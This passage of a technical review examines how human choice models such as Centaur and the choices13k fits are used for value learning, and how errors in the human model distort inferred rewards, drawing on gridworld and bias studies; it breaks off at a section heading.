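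This comparison gave the small model an advantage, because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to 80% of the 375 participants in the same dataset, while Centaur had not been trained on the task. In the Centaur paper's own three-option test, neither model had been fitted to data from the new task, and the small model did much worse than Centaur. Together, the two results suggest refitting a suitable formula when there are data from the new task, and using a broadly trained model when there are none. Namazova and colleagues also point out that the usual comparison puts specialised models at a disadvantage, because it uses the same parameter values for everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit these models to each participant.

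Some of Centaur's results may not require training on human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step planning task. These models fit human behaviour almost as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that a good task description can partly replace training on human choices, at least for this task.

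Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. An observation model doesn't have to reproduce human memory, so these objections matter less for value learning than the doubts about how Centaur responds to a stated goal.

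Centaur's defenders argue that it still imitates people better overall than the alternatives do. A commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme, because they tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with its normal instructions. Liu and Ding agree that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

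Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, offer some support for this defence. They measured how people go about three tasks, for example how often they return to a card-sorting rule that has just failed. Centaur's averages differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for three general-purpose models from 2025. When they trained language models on human choices in a single task, the gap was 0.40 on that task and 0.62 on a different one. Training the models to match the process measures directly reduced the gap to 0.22 on the same task, but it was 0.66 on a different one. Centaur's broad training seems to have carried over better than training on one task, although some of the 160 experiments it was trained on may have resembled the tests.

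### Theories found on simulated people

A simulator can also help researchers find a theory that they then test on people. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which participants chose between two products based on four expert ratings. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule. In the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and trusting the best expert. The new model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was still easy to interpret.

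Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, automated the whole process with a system called AUTOCOG (Automated Cognitive Scientist). Language-model agents design experiments for which two competing theories predict different choices, 25 participants simulated by Centaur make the choices, and another agent judges which theory predicted them better. The system then rewrites the weaker theory as a new program and repeats the process, which it did for 25 rounds without any human participants.

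The choices were again between two products, this time with up to five numerical ratings of differing reliability. In one starting theory, people choose the product that is better on the most reliable rating where the two differ, and in the other they choose the product that wins on more ratings. In the best theory AUTOCOG found, people also check ratings in order of reliability, but they stop only when a difference stands out from the others. If none does, they add up all the differences, giving more weight to more reliable ratings.

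Jagadish and colleagues tested the theories on ten experiments with people. The two final theories, found using simulated data, had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the starting theories. They came close to the 0.018 error of theories that AUTOCOG had earlier found using human participants, even though those earlier theories had the advantage of being tested on the same ten experiments in which they were found.

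The result is good evidence that a theory found on Centaur can hold for people. The improvement over the starting theories is less impressive, because neither of them uses the size of the difference in ratings, and almost any theory that did would have had an advantage.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that choosing between theories requires less accuracy than estimating behaviour. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product and another predicts 30%. If the true share is 75% and Centaur's estimate is 65%, the estimate is still closer to the right theory's prediction. The same error matters more in reward inference. With β = 1, a share of 75% implies a preference of 1.10 units, while 65% implies only 0.62.

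The researchers also explain that this task suited Centaur because the model's training data included a similar task with yes-or-no ratings, participants got no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last. They recommend switching to human participants when an experiment differs greatly from the training data or when the remaining theories make similar predictions.

### Time, purchases and moral dilemmas

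There seems to be no published test that takes a model fitted only to gambles and applies it unchanged to choices over time, such as $50 now or $100 in a year. The models from choices13k have no input for a delay. In the 2024 version of their work, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with a separate formula for such choices:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × x / (1 + a × delay))

Here x is the amount, and a larger a means a less patient person. Both a and β come from choices over time. Marantz and Plonsky cite a study by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths in which language models trained on arithmetic predict both risky choices and choices over time. Because that training didn't use human choices, the study doesn't test transfer from one kind of human choice to the other.

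An engineer could still carry over part of a gamble model, such as the utility curve, and doing so can change a machine's decisions. Suppose a person finds $50 now and $100 in a year equally good. If utility is proportional to money, as in the formula above, waiting a year halves the value of an outcome. If the person's choices between gambles imply a utility of x^0.74, waiting a year cuts the value by only 40%. Both versions predict similar choices about money. For example, $100 in two years is worth $33 today under the first version and $32 under the second. But suppose a machine is booking a holiday for this person, who would enjoy next year's trip 1.8 times as much as this year's. The machine books this year's trip if it uses the first version and waits if it uses the second. A transfer test would have to establish whether the curve from gambles is the right one for delayed money.

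For purchases, the closest evidence here comes from the product experiments, but these studied how people combine experts' ratings when told how reliable each rating is. Value learning would have to infer the weights a shopper gives to price and taste. The theory that AUTOCOG found has a place for such weights, so an engineer could try different values there and see which best explain the purchases. This assumes that people treat their own priorities as they treat an expert's reliability.

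The best evidence that Centaur carries over to moral choices comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Centaur predicted the answers better than the original Llama, with no training on that experiment. To enter the same dilemma into the mixture of theories, an engineer would first have to express each death as a sum of money that the person answering gains or loses.

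## How much does a small error in the human model distort the inferred reward?

No observation model will match a person exactly, especially one fitted to choices between gambles and then applied to grocery shopping. Value learning can tolerate this if a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Two mathematical analyses of this problem reach almost opposite conclusions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) expect more accurate models of people to lead to more accurate rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

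Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure the error in the human model by its divergence from real behaviour (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If people choose A over B with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the prediction is exactly right, and it grows quickly when people often do something the model considers very unlikely.

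### A nearly perfect model with the wrong reward

The first result is that even a very small error in the human model can greatly distort the inferred reward. However small the limit on a person's divergence from the assumed model, there is a possible person who stays within it but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards. This is true for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, even though the limit applies in every situation and for every reward the person might have.

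The proof tailors such a person to the observed actions. Suppose somebody sets a heating dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether they like low or high settings. The observer assumes noisy rationality, sees the dial at the very top and infers a taste for high settings. But people who like low settings, and only they, might be a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a setting within a tiny sliver at the top of the dial. If the sliver covers a trillionth of the dial, they still pick it less than once in a thousand times, and the divergence is only about 0.01. An observer who knew about this quirk would take the top setting as evidence of a taste for low settings. Narrowing the sliver makes the divergence as small as we like.

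Hong, Bhatia and Dragan think this is unlikely to happen in practice, since the quirk has to be exactly where the observer happened to look. The theorem also requires continuous actions, such as positions on a dial. In a choice between two gambles, a model that is nearly right about the share of people choosing one gamble is nearly right about both, so there is no narrow range of actions where a quirk could go unnoticed. The construction therefore doesn't directly threaten the models fitted to choices13k, though some of them may have other weaknesses with a similar effect.

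### When the reward error has a limit

The second result is positive. If r\* is the true reward and r̂ the one that best fits the data under the assumed model, then on average over datasets

‖r̂ − r\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average on the right covers the situations the person actually encounters, and the assumed model makes its predictions from the true reward. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, a condition the theorem requires of both the assumed model and the person's real behaviour. The condition holds if the logarithm of the probability of an observed choice, plotted against the candidate reward, bends downwards everywhere by at least c, so that the curve has no flat stretches and no second peak. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan explain informally that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further.

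At the true reward, the assumed model fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, and the divergence is the size of this shortfall. The inferred reward fits better than the true one, but by no more than the shortfall. Because the fit curve bends, moving a distance d from the best-fitting reward reduces the fit by at least c/2 × d², which limits how far the true reward can be from the inferred one. With unlimited data, this argument uses only the curvature of the assumed model, which an engineer can check.

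The error in the hurried shopper's case is close to the theorem's limit. The shopper prefers wheat by half a unit but buys it on only 38% of trips, while noisy rationality with β = 1 predicts 62% from the true reward. The divergence is 0.122. For a choice between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.235 for preferences of up to half a unit either way. The squared error can therefore be at most 2/0.235 × 0.122 = 1.04. The observer infers a half-unit preference for oats, so the actual squared error is 1.

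The observer can't know this, because calculating the 0.122 requires the true reward. The theorem specifies how good the human model must be, but a good fit after inferring the reward doesn't show that the model is that good.

The limit also loosens as preferences get stronger. At a choice share of 50%, c is 0.25 and the multiplier 2/c is 8. The multiplier rises to 42 at 95% and about 200 at 99%. The theorem assumes that the data and the correct human model together determine the true reward, so it does not cover sampling error or the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

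Log-concavity can fail even in simple cases. In a small grid described by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, going up is the best move if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up then supports two separate ranges of reward. Noisy rationality has the same problem when the unknown is a single number for risk aversion, because of the anomaly Apesteguia and Ballester found.

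### Gridworlds and a landing game

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan tested the relationship on simulated people in three 8-by-4 gridworlds. Reaching the goal was worth 3 and reaching a nearer waypoint was worth 1. There was lava to avoid, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The observer assumed noisy rationality and searched for the value of the goal between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, and others were short-sighted. In all three gridworlds, a small divergence came with a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

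These experiments matter because the theory gives little assurance for such tasks. For short-sighted people, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̂ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ\*))

A discount factor is the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 for the observer's assumption and the person, the upper bound on the divergence is 500. The squared reward error in the gridworlds could never exceed 4, so a limit on that error based on a divergence of 500 is of no practical use.

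Another experiment used Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated players misjudged the engines or were still learning the game. The observer inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observations at a time, with the same result.

The last experiment used flights by ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan trained a program to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human behaviour. The observer's model blended this program with near-perfect play. As the program's share of the blend grew, both the divergence and the reward error fell, and a small model error never caused a disastrous reward error.

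This is one of the few tests based on human behaviour in which the experimenters knew the true reward, because they placed the landing pad. But their blend moves straight towards the true behaviour as the human portion increases, and matches it exactly at 100%. Real progress in modelling people is less uniform, since replacing prospect theory with the mixture of theories improves many predictions but may worsen others, including ones that matter for inferring a particular person's reward. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment.

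### Comparing rewards by how they rank behaviour

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by squared distance. Doubling every reward can create a large distance, though a machine would make all the same decisions. Reversing a tiny preference creates almost no distance, though the machine would make the opposite decision. They use a measure called a STARC metric, which compares how two rewards rank policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation). It first removes any part of a reward that doesn't affect this ranking, such as a constant added to everything. It then scales what is left to a length of one and takes half the distance between the results:

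d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

where s is the reward after these two steps. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that a machine following the wrong reward loses only a small fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible results.

With only oats and wheat to choose from, the distance between two rewards is 0 or 1, unless one of them gives both grains the same value. A shopper who prefers wheat by 0.01 buys it on 50.25% of trips, and one who prefers oats by 0.01 buys wheat on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore produce the largest possible error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if small changes in the reward produce small changes in predicted behaviour, as they do under noisy rationality,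 then no limit on the model's error, however strict, can guarantee a distance below 1.

The longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that its proof shows a small error causing serious distortion only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. But the same problem can occur with large rewards. If a shopper values wheat at 10.01 and oats at 10, swapping the two numbers reverses the ranking while barely affecting behaviour. Ruling out small rewards therefore isn't enough. For a choice between two options, ruling out near-indifference would stop a small error in the model from reversing the ranking.

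Their other negative results concern the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the results of their actions. Suppose someone can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way, and we change their reward by adding 900 for reaching the café and subtracting 1,000 for the walk home from there, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts for 900, so the changes cancel out and behaviour stays the same. With a factor of 0.91, the loss counts for 910, so stopping at the café becomes 10 units less attractive. If the person's factor is 0.90, we can't tell from their behaviour which of the two rewards they have, but for an observer who assumes 0.91, the two rewards favour different choices. Larger numbers would make the difference as large as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer with even a slightly wrong discount factor can't guarantee a distance below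 0.5.

The same holds for a slightly wrong model of what actions lead to. Imagine someone on ice who tries to step right and is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 for moving straight and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves identically under either. On firm ground, a step to the right always goes straight, so it earns 1 under the first function and loses 1 under the second.

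Skalse and Abate also show that an error in the noisy-rationality model is tolerable exactly when the person behaves just as a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward would. A wrong β is always harmless by this standard, because it only rescales the reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), required the inferred reward to give exactly the right ranking of policies or the right best policies, so it did not distinguish small errors from large ones.

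### Why the two groups disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they define success differently.

| | Hong, Bhatia and Dragan | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | Squared distance between rewards | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Possible rewards | One reward fits best under the true model | Any reward, unless restricted |
| Guarantee | Average over datasets, at the true reward | Worst case over all rewards |
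| Wrong β | Counts as an error | Harmless |

For the nearly indifferent shopper, the first standard gives a squared error of 0.0004, while the second gives the maximum distance. If a machine buys the wrong cereal, this shopper loses only 0.01 units, but that is all there was to gain. The first standard seems better for a machine that makes many decisions, since errors about trivial preferences should count for little. It is less suitable for comparing people, because it depends on the unit of each person's reward.

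The café example also needs an odd reward, with huge gains and losses that nearly cancel. A sensible prior would make such rewards very unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their results, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

A natural restriction for gambles is that a prize is worth the same whichever gamble pays it. A wrong probability weight, like the wrong belief about the ice, is an error about what actions lead to, but this restriction limits the damage. For the person who was indifferent between $50 and a 60% chance of $100, a wrong weight could change a machine's decision, but a small error in the weight caused only a small error in the utility exponent. If the worth of $100 could depend on the gamble, the wrong weight would leave that worth almost unconstrained. An engineer who treats context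 dependence as a preference gives up part of this protection.

The optimistic results are therefore the better guide to single choices between gambles, which involve no discounting and where the restriction is plausible. The pessimistic results matter more when a machine learns from long sequences of actions by someone whose patience and beliefs it has to guess. Under either set of results, a moderate bias can still do harm, as the supermarket shelf example shows.

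### Equal squared errors, unequal damage

Researchers mostly compare models of choices13k by mean squared error, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's limit depends on the divergence. For small errors, the two are related by

D ≈ (p − q)² / (2 × p × (1 − p))

At a share of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.0475, so the same squared error produces about five times as much divergence at 95% as at 50%. The next table shows the effect of a three-percentage-point prediction error. The last column gives the resulting error in the inferred preference, assuming that the observer uses noisy rationality with β = 1 and that the model's log-odds are off by the same amount whatever the reward.

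| True share | Predicted share | Squared error | Divergence | Error in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 92% | 0.0009 | 0.0070 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 98% | 0.0009 | 0.0163 | 0.95 |

For errors this large, the direction also matters, and overconfident predictions are the most harmful. In the extreme case, a model predicts 100% when the true share is 98%. Its squared error is only 0.0004, but its divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the other 2% of choices.

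Mean squared error can therefore favor the model that distorts inferred preferences more. Suppose the true shares for two choices are 95% and 50%. Model X predicts 92% and 50%, while model Y predicts 95% and 54%. Model X has the lower mean squared error, 0.00045 compared with 0.0008. But its average divergence is more than twice as high, and its worst error in an inferred preference is 0.50 units, compared with 0.16 for model Y.

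*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes a related problem in noisy rationality itself. When some preferences have probabilities near 0 or 1, small changes in those probabilities can greatly alter what the model predicts for other pairs. If 95% of people choose A over B and 95% choose C over B, the model predicts an even split between A and C. If the first figure rises to 98%, the model predicts that 72% will choose A over C. If C and B were evenly matched instead, raising the share who choose A over B from 50% to 53% would raise the prediction for A over C by only three points.

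Centaur's score, the negative log-likelihood, equals on average the divergence plus an amount that depends only on how variable people's choices are. When two models are scored on the same choices, the difference between their average scores therefore reflects the difference in their divergence. But a lower score doesn't ensure an accurate inferred reward if the model hardly responds to a stated goal, because c is then close to zero.

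An engineer could rescore the existing models of choices13k by divergence without collecting new data. The ranking might not change much, since the best models lead by a wide margin. But their advantage for reward inference could be much larger or smaller than the 45% reduction in squared error that the mixture of theories achieves over neural prospect theory.

### Does the mixture of theories meet the condition?

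No one seems to have published a test of whether the mixture of theories is log-concave in the reward. The argument below is inferred from the model's design and uses the same invented numbers as the earlier examples.

Where the model predicts a fixed share, the curve is flat and c is zero. In the choice between a concert ticket and an even chance of $20 or $40, that share was 90% for any ticket worth more than $40. Suppose a person values the ticket at $400 and would take it 89% of the time. The prediction is off by one percentage point, a divergence of about 0.0005. But if the part of the model that compares values predicts 89% for a ticket worth $39, then $39 is the best-fitting reward, and the observer underestimates the ticket's value by about a factor of ten. This is much like the heating dial, but with an ordinary choice between two options instead of a strange quirk.

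The switching part can also fail by producing a second peak. In the earlier example, prizes of $15 and $23 gave the same predicted share. If the true value is $15 and the model's prediction for it is off by even a fraction of a percentage point, $23 may fit better.

Other choices by the same person can partly fix this problem. The argument for the limit only requires the curve to bend on average across all the observed choices, so one well-chosen gamble can provide curvature that another lacks. Before relying on the model, an engineer could check whether the choices provide enough curvature by simulating people with known rewards and plotting how well each candidate reward fits their choices.

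If prospect theory has fixed probability weights and a separate reward for each outcome, the log-odds of each choice are a weighted sum of the rewards, so the likelihood can't have a second peak. It can still be flat in some directions if the gambles don't distinguish certain rewards or if the zero point of the rewards isn't fixed. Prospect theory may therefore put a limit on the reward error, which the mixture of theories doesn't, even though the mixture has lower prediction error.

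### When better prediction guarantees a better reward

A better predictor guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error if three conditions hold. First, the model must be log-concave in the reward, with a c at least as large as that of the model it replaces. Second, it must have a lower divergence on the choices the machine will observe. Third, its predictions must be better given the person's true reward, which is usually unknown. Data from choices13k meet the third condition only to the extent that the dollar payoffs reflect what participants wanted.

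Even then, the guarantee applies only in the limit, and a more accurate human model can still produce a less accurate reward. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between oats and wheat and buys each half of the time in two different shops. One model predicts that an indifferent shopper will choose wheat 53% of the time in the first shop and 47% in the second, while another predicts 52% in both. The second model's predictions are more accurate, but the first model's errors cancel out, so an observer using the first correctly infers indifference, while an observer using the second infers a slight preference for oats. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's statement that refining the human model will "monotonically improve" the learned reward is therefore too strong.

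Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed that reward inference is stable when the errors are of a convenient kind:

- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) limits the reward error by the error in the logarithms of the action probabilities, plus an error in estimated long-run values. The use of logarithms again makes extreme probabilities important. The first term also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 for a discount factor of 0.98.
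- *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learners with an inexact model of a partly hidden situation. With suitable settings, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the learner's error.
- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for people who are slightly mistaken about their objective, and proves that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the one their behaviour expresses. It assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the behaviour, which is essentially the kind of error that Skalse and Abate found to be tolerable.

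None of these results covers a context-dependent model like those fitted to choices13k. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a misspecified formula for the reward can bias the estimates, and recommends more flexible formulas. But it still assumes that noisy rationality links reward to behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, although Hong, Bhatia and Dragan concluded the opposite from most of their results.

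A flexible model can also predict people's choices best without being right about how people work. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) adapted 20 image-recognition networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then had each network produce artificial judgments, refitted all 20 networks to those judgments, and checked whether the network that had produced them predicted new ones best. It did in less than 80% of the simulations, even when the networks were fitted to millions of judgments. The study concerned perception, not values, but an engineer choosing between flexible choice models by their predictive accuracy faces the same difficulty.

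Two models can even agree on every choice between two options and still disagree about choices among three or more. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) describes a person who values three items at 3, 2 and 1. Under both noisy rationality and an alternative with differently shaped noise, the person picks the best item over the worst 88.1% of the time. When all three are on offer, noisy rationality predicts shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the alternative predicts 70.2%, 24.5% and 5.3%. If the alternative is right, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude from the alternative's shares that the best item is worth 2.6 units more than the worst, when the true difference is 2. This error might never show up in choices between two gambles, like those in choices13k.

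## Does learning the human model beat assuming one?

The theorems on reward error start from a human model of a given quality, but an engineer must first get such a model, either by assuming a formula or by learning one from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) compared these two approaches. Its results are old and come from simulated people, but no later study tests the idea more directly.

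### Five biases in a gridworld

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and they could slip sideways on any move. One person planned optimally and five had a bias. The overconfident person underestimated the risk of slipping, while the underconfident one took needless detours. The short-sighted person planned only a few steps ahead. The last two overvalued immediate rewards. The "naive" one set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. Adding a noisy version of each person brought the total to twelve.

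Shah and colleagues modelled the planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward for every square and returns the probability of each move. Its structure is based on value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. To infer a reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until the predicted moves matched the person's.

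A neural network learned the planner in two ways, each using 8,000 examples of a person's behaviour. In the first, it was given the true rewards for 7,000 grids, learned how the person planned, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, it was given no true rewards. It first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and then the planner and the rewards were adjusted together to fit the person's behaviour. For comparison, rewards were also inferred with networks trained to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational planner and then left unchanged, which amounts to assuming a human model.

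They scored each inferred reward by having a machine plan optimally for it and measuring how much of the attainable true reward the machine collected. The first two columns of the table show their average results for the six people without noise and the six with noise.

| Human model | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
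| Assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learned, without that starting point | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

Learning beat both assumptions on average when the network had known rewards or a sensible starting point. But much of the advantage came from not having to know whether a person was noisy. An engineer who knew whether each person was noisy and chose the matching assumption would have averaged about 86%, nearly the same as learning from an optimal starting point.

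Known rewards helped more, but only for the two noisy people who overvalued immediate rewards. For them, the network with known rewards recovered nearly 99% of the attainable reward, compared with about 76% when assuming noisy rationality. For the other four noisy people, both methods averaged 89%.

Training on known rewards is the closest counterpart to using a model fitted to choices13k, where the dollar payoffs serve as the known rewards. It works only if people plan the same way when the learner doesn't know the reward. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their simulated people only had to plan the same way in another grid, whereas a model fitted to gambles might have to explain grocery shopping. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human feedback treats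 a person's behaviour as fixed over time, which is doubtful for anyone still learning a task.

### The best predictor recovered almost none of the reward

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each combination of planner and inferred reward predicted a person's moves after they had rearranged the walls but left the rewards in place. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Human model | Moves predicted | Attainable reward recovered |
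|---|---|---|
| Learned, without a starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assumed optimal | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The network without a starting point was the best predictor for all twelve people, yet its inferred rewards were nearly useless. The exact planner, which used value iteration instead of a network, recovered the most reward here but predicted moves barely better than guessing among the five possible actions. Shah and colleagues don't explain this low accuracy. They note that high accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but this was also true for the networks.

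Prediction uses the planner and the reward together, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. The reward test separates them, because the machine plans optimally for the inferred reward and doesn't use the learned planner. Suppose an observer must learn both β and a shopper's preference for wheat over oats, Δ, from the fact that the shopper buys wheat on 62% of trips. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds of buying wheat are

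β × Δ = 0.5

A β of 1 with a preference of 0.5 for wheat fits the purchases perfectly, but so does a β of −1 with a preference of 0.5 for oats, which describes someone who tends to buy what they like less. Both pairs predict the same purchases, but a machine given the second reward function would buy oats.

The starting point determines which β and preference the observer finds. If the observer starts with β = 1 and no preference, and adjusts both numbers in small steps to improve the fit, the search ends near β = 1.10 and a preference of 0.455 for wheat. If it starts with β = −1 instead, it ends near −1.10 and an equally strong preference for oats. Starting from a model of optimal choice therefore adds the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish this.

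A neural planner can fail in many ways besides reversing a sign. The 2.6% and its margin of error are identical for all twelve people, so unless the table contains a mistake, the inferred reward may hardly have depended on their behaviour. A variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn shows the same pattern, averaging 85.0% with the optimal starting point and −3.9% without it. The negative average means that the machine collected more penalties than rewards.

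This problem doesn't arise when training models on choices13k, because the payoffs are fixed. It could return if an engineer adjusted such a model to one person while also inferring that person's reward. Starting from the crowd's model might then help, as starting from the optimal planner did here, but the engineer would need to check the inferred reward as well as the predictions.

### The cost of approximate planning

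For the optimal person, replacing the exact planner with a learned network reduced the recovered reward from 98.1% to about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their detailed results support this only for the six people without noise. For them, the exact planner averaged 96%, although it modelled none of their biases, compared with 87% for the learned planners. For the six noisy people, the exact planner averaged only 48%, compared with 92% for the planner learned from known rewards. Real people are noisy, so a comparison with an exact planner that allows for noise would be more useful, but the study doesn't include one.

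The loss comes from approximating a plan with many steps. The network performed ten rounds of calculation, each of which mainly passes value between neighbouring squares, so a reward on the far side of the grid may have had too little influence. A choice between two gambles has no later steps, so this loss shouldn't arise there. Given the probability weights and a candidate reward, a model such as neural prospect theory can calculate Σ π(p) × r(x) exactly. A fitted choice model can still be hard to invert for other reasons, such as the flat stretches in the mixture of theories.

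*Supervised Reward Inference* repeated the gridworld test without learning a planner, using a network that maps a person's behaviour directly to a reward for each square. With 5,000 training examples, it recovered nearly all the attainable reward for every kind of person, and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method each time. The paper suggests that learning a planner and then inverting it had been the bottleneck.

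The same approach worked for a simulated robot arm. The network received only gestures, in which the arm reached towards a goal without picking anything up, and inferred a reward for moving an object there. A robot trained on that reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. But when the training data missed situations that the robot later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had loopholes that the robot could exploit.

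This weakens the case for learning an observation model when researchers have many examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. But the new behaviour must come from the same kind of person in the same kind of task, and choices13k has no examples of people who wanted different things.

### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Shah and colleagues' results combine two questions, how much an accurate model of a bias could help and how well a network can learn one. Chan and colleagues isolated the first by giving the observer the exact formula for each bias. They started from the equation that a rational planner uses to value a situation s:

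V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

The sum is over the situations s′ that action a might lead to, and the maximum is over the available actions. P is the probability of each result, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. There were eight biases, each in several strengths, and each changes one part of the equation. For example, replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives noisy rationality, raising the probability of good results gives optimism, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness.

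The main tests used 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. The unknown reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidates. After watching up to 30 steps from each starting point, the observer applied Bayes' rule exactly. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

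When the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength. With 30 steps, optimism at its best strength helped the most. A biased person can react to differences in reward that a rational person would ignore. In one small grid, a rational person walked around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted person went for the nearer reward only when it was worth 1, so their choice revealed its value.

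Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to similar driving, so the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50%.

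The exception was the bias they named after prospect theory. It turns a gain of r into log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size into −c × log(1 + r), where c sets the strength of loss aversion. They note that this is equivalent to planning rationally for a different reward. They don't say why it failed to help, but the equivalence may explain why. Suppose someone must choose between 2 units for certain and an even chance of x or nothing. A rational person takes the gamble if x is above 4, and a person with this bias takes it if x is above 8. The bias moves the threshold, but either way the choice shows only whether x is above it.

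Choices made according to prospect theory may still be informative. Chan and colleagues' version has no probability weighting or decision noise, while the models fitted to choices13k have both. With noise, the share of people taking the gamble would also depend on how far x is from the threshold.

### Wrong biases and roughly right ones

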